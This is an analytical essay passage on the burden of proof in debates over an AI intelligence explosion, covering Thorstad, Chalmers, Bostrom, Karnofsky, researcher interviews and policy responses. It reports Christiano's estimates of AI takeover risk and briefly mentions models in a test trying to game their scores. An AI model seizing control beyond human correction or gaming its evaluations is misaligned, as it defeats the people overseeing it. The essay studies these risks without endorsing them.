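Thorstad's third and fourth reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instant and the rest can't improve, the whole process runs only ten times faster. But a tenfold speed-up of AI research would fit a decade of progress into a year. Physical limits rule out infinite growth, but they don't show that AI would stop near human ability.

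The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

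The linear result for chess and Go partly reflects the Elo scale, on which a program that gains points steadily improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, although it covers mostly tidy tasks and the shape of its growth may partly reflect how METR spaced the task lengths.

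### The premise in Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that AI as intelligent as people would lead to AI more intelligent than people, which would lead to AI far beyond human intelligence. He argued that this would happen unless something stopped the process, such as a disaster or a decision not to continue.

Thorstad attacks the step that Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing other intelligent systems rises in proportion. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a thousandfold in about 73 generations. If each gain is instead only nine-tenths of the previous one (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), every generation still improves on the last, but intelligence never reaches three times its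 starting level.

Chalmers supported the thesis by suggesting that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it can't show that gains stay proportionate later. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still designed no computers.

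Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with little support from this example, but they don't show that it is false. To meet the burden of proof, someone would have to measure how much each generation of AI contributes to the next over several generations, which was impossible in 2010 and is only now becoming possible.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom models the rate of AI improvement as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. To argue that the difficulty could fall as AI improves, he supposes that capability has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which he considers broadly consistent with Moore's law. Thorstad points out that chip research grew 18-fold while Moore's law held. Effort was therefore not constant, which removes Bostrom's historical reason for expecting hyperbolic growth.

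### Does the lack of a precedent count?

Bostrom acknowledged that a transition taking anywhere from minutes to a few years "lacks precedent outside myth and religion", which gives it a base rate of zero. He seems to have mentioned this mostly to introduce the view he then argued against, but some readers thought the lack of precedent was substantial evidence against such a transition.

How much the lack of a past transition should count depends on how often people have had comparable reasons to expect one. If they often had such reasons and nothing happened, today's reasons deserve less trust. The lack of a transition barely changes the odds if people never had such reasons before, because everyone would have predicted it.

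*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams extended the doubling rate of coal extraction to human thought and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Von Foerster and his colleagues predicted that human population would approach infinity in 2026. These failures are a good reason to distrust forecasts that a curve will go vertical by a particular date. They are weaker evidence about AI research, because Adams was extending a trend and von Foerster's mechanism depended on how many children people chose to have.

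### How Karnofsky sets the burden

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky tried to work out how large the burden of proof is. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had produced several of the reports he drew on. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI that could lead to a radically different future, in particular by automating nearly all the human work that advances science and technology.

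Karnofsky thought that the reaction "that's too wild" usually rests on a simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very unlikely. If someone says their start-up will be the next Google, a listener can point to the huge number of start-ups that weren't. That comparison supplies a starting probability, and the founder then has to explain what makes this company different. The table applies this method to Karnofsky's own forecasts. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that further evidence would need to have to move someone from the starting probability to Karnofsky's.

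| Claim | Starting probability | Karnofsky's probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | at least 1.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2060 | 13% | about 50% | 6.7 |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 20% | about 67% | 8 |
| This is the most important century | 0.1% | 15–30% | 180 to 430 |

The first three starting probabilities come from Davidson's semi-informative priors. A single piece of evidence would have to be strong to supply a ratio of 8, but several moderately good pieces could supply it together. On this view, transformative AI this century isn't an extraordinary claim, because people have been trying to build AI for less than a lifetime and much of the total effort will happen in the coming decades.

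The bottom row shows how much depends on the starting point. If humanity's future is as long as its past, its history spans between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and only one can be the most important. Karnofsky raised the lowest of these figures by arguing that people alive now would be very early in a long history, and that a civilisation able to spread across the galaxy could plausibly begin within the next 10,000 years. He accepted that a gap of about a hundredfold remained, and tried to narrow it by noting that the world economy had grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history.

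Karnofsky also considered the objection that the world economy has grown by only a few per cent a year for two centuries, so it doesn't change as fast as his forecast implies. He found this a good reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI before 2036, but replied that growth had mostly accelerated over the longer record. That reply is weaker if Garfinkel is right that the early data are poor.

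The other objection is that enthusiasts have always said human-level AI would arrive soon. The review Karnofsky cited found that optimism about it peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards expected it soon. So there was one period of failed forecasts, which is weaker evidence against current forecasts than an unbroken series would be.

Most of the essay is about when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky gave at least a 50% chance that people would soon afterwards stop being the main force in world events. A high probability of arrival by 2060 doesn't itself support that figure, since someone could accept his timeline and still expect a slow takeoff.

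### What sceptics owe

Fisher and Severini distinguish strong and weak versions of each side. A strong believer says AI will inevitably transform society, and a weak one says it probably will. They place a strong burden of proof on those who expect transformation, and it is clearly heaviest for those who call it inevitable.

The same distinction applies to doubt. A skeptic who says only "I haven't seen enough evidence of an explosion" is claiming very little and needs little support. But "AI progress will stall before it passes human researchers" is a forecast, so it needs a mechanism for the stall and some reason to think the mechanism will take effect in time.

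El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that 60 years without sustained AI self-improvement should make people more sceptical of catastrophe. For almost all of that time, however, AI couldn't do any AI research, so both believers and sceptics would have expected no self-improvement. He also reports that annual gains on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose about fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

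The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, quoted in Häggström's *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), raises a more demanding objection. She calls it "completely baseless" to claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can specify the steps a machine would take to build a smarter one. Häggström replies that, by this standard, nobody could forecast an invention without having already invented it. Szilard, for example, worked out in 1933 how a chain reaction could run before he knew of an element that would sustain one. Hattiangadi's point still counts against a confident date, since a forecaster who can't list the missing steps can't say how long they will take.

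Farmer and Lafond's tests support extending the trend as a starting point for technologies already known to be improving, at least for a few years ahead. Someone who expects the time horizon to level off next year and someone who expects its doubling time to fall sharply are both predicting a departure from the trend, so both need to explain what would cause it.

Someone who expects the current trend to continue can predict substantial change without predicting an explosion. METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in seven doublings, or a little over two years.

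### Patel, Williams and the researchers

Patel calls his forecast of superintelligence by 2030 "a wild claim", which amounts to accepting that he must provide evidence for it. Much of his case rests on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. He grants that AI has done best where it can check its answers, and has shown little sign of asking deep new questions. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where a training recipe that works is valuable even if nobody understands why.

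He also cites OpenAI's figures on its own researchers. The heaviest tenth of AI users among them went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. This shows that OpenAI expects the agents to be useful, but it doesn't show how much faster its models improve as a result.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers several critics, including a reader who uses AI at work every day and said Patel's account didn't match what he saw. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but his argument requires only that it be good at AI research. He expects AI with that ability to bring as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

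Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody first has to decide what to measure, and that most of the work is turning vague goals into scores that a model can't game. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also addressed the training data those models would need, describing a study he had paid for in which better data explained more of the progress since 2019 than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and machine-generated text, which is work AI researchers already do.

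Patel's examples counter the claim that no useful measures exist, but they don't resolve Wu's worry about gaming. In Epoch AI's test the goal was easy to score, and both models still tried to get good results by luck. The best evidence for Patel would be a model that invents several training methods it hasn't seen and that are as good as recent human ones. He would also need to show that the resulting speed-up keeps growing, which METR's comparison of two periods can't establish.

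Williams puts the evidential burden on people like Patel, but he also places demands on sceptics. What he calls responsible scepticism accepts that AI is improving rapidly and doesn't assume that human abilities have some mysterious basis that machines can't copy. He finds no decisive argument against rapid self-improvement, and says the best sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will go, not its direction. Sceptics must therefore allow that they could be wrong, and he thinks this should weigh heavily in collective decisions. A sceptic could make a stronger case by showing that a particular bottleneck already slows AI research and that better models don't relieve it.

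Where someone works also affects which side they expect to justify itself. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at leading AI companies said their managers encouraged discussion of self-improvement. Academics said that raising it could make someone look like a crackpot, and one professor said, "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia". In effect, academics who believe in self-improvement have to justify bringing it up, while company researchers who doubt it may have more to explain.

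Each group had reasons to discount the other. Company researchers had watched at close range as earlier objections to AI progress failed. But companies attract believers, and exaggeration can help them raise money. Only two of the 25 people interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. The sample can't show what the field as a whole believes, since 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part.

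The interviewers also asked participants what would change their minds. Participants in eight interviews mentioned coding ability, often citing METR's time horizon, and those in five mentioned demonstrations such as a newly discovered algorithm or success in a mathematics competition. One participant wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive. Another thought a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away.

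AI has since reached some of these milestones and come closer to others. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes well beyond a competition medal, and by May 2026 the horizon had doubled three or four times from the one or two hours of the previous summer. A tenfold gain in productivity has not been shown. If the same people gave the same answers today, either they would be ignoring their own tests or the tests never captured what they doubted. One participant warned of the second problem, saying that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it tracks the risk people care about.

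### How sure people must be before acting

Someone might refuse to buy AI shares because progress could stall, and still want the government to plan for progress to continue. These positions are consistent because the investor loses money if progress stalls, while an unprepared government is in trouble if it continues.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a minimal case of this kind, arguing that superintelligence is only a matter of time and that uncertainty combined with high stakes is enough to justify caution. A version of the argument discussed in *the basic argument for ai safety* adds that people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. One reader objected that, out of all possible decades, any given one has a very small chance of being when superintelligence arrives. The bottom row of Karnofsky's table uses the same calculation,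 and the same reply applies, because decades in which companies spend heavily on building AI aren't typical.

Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, made a much stronger claim at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, he meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth and people could not stop them. He put the chance at about 50% if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

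Christiano put the risk of AI takeover in the next year alone closer to 10% than to 1%. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* as saying "they should stop that right now".

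By Christiano's figures, a takeover next year is unlikely, so his case for stopping rests on the practical burden of proof. A pause that would halve a 10% risk is worthwhile if it does less than 5% of the harm a takeover would do. He would place the burden on the companies, which could meet part of it by showing that their security is good enough to let them slow down later.

The 10% estimate is a judgement, and people who reject it can fairly ask for the evidence behind it. But if the loss is as large as Christiano believes, they would need to lower the estimate a long way to change the conclusion. It may be easier to dispute how much the pause would help. If the pause would reduce the risk by only a hundredth, or raise it by giving less careful developers time to catch up, the same 10% no longer supports pausing.

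Warnings can also do harm when they turn out to be wrong. The mistimed warnings of 2023 and 2024 that Lambert recalls cast doubt on the future of open-source AI. In practice, the burden of proof therefore depends on the proposal, and better monitoring of AI companies requires much less certainty than a halt to research.

Thorstad draws the opposite practical lesson from his argument. He says that if an explosion is unlikely, planning for one is less urgent, for example by getting companies to agree in advance to share enormous profits. Lower odds reduce the value of such plans, but he doesn't estimate how low the odds would have to be before a plan that takes little effort stopped being worthwhile. He also notes that some arguments for catastrophic risk don't need an explosion. People who make those arguments have to explain how less powerful AI could overcome human resistance, and why people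 should act now if the danger will arrive more slowly.

People who disagree about the evidence can still agree about what to do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about four would move Erdil to even odds. Neither thinks society should wait for that evidence before making a serious plan.
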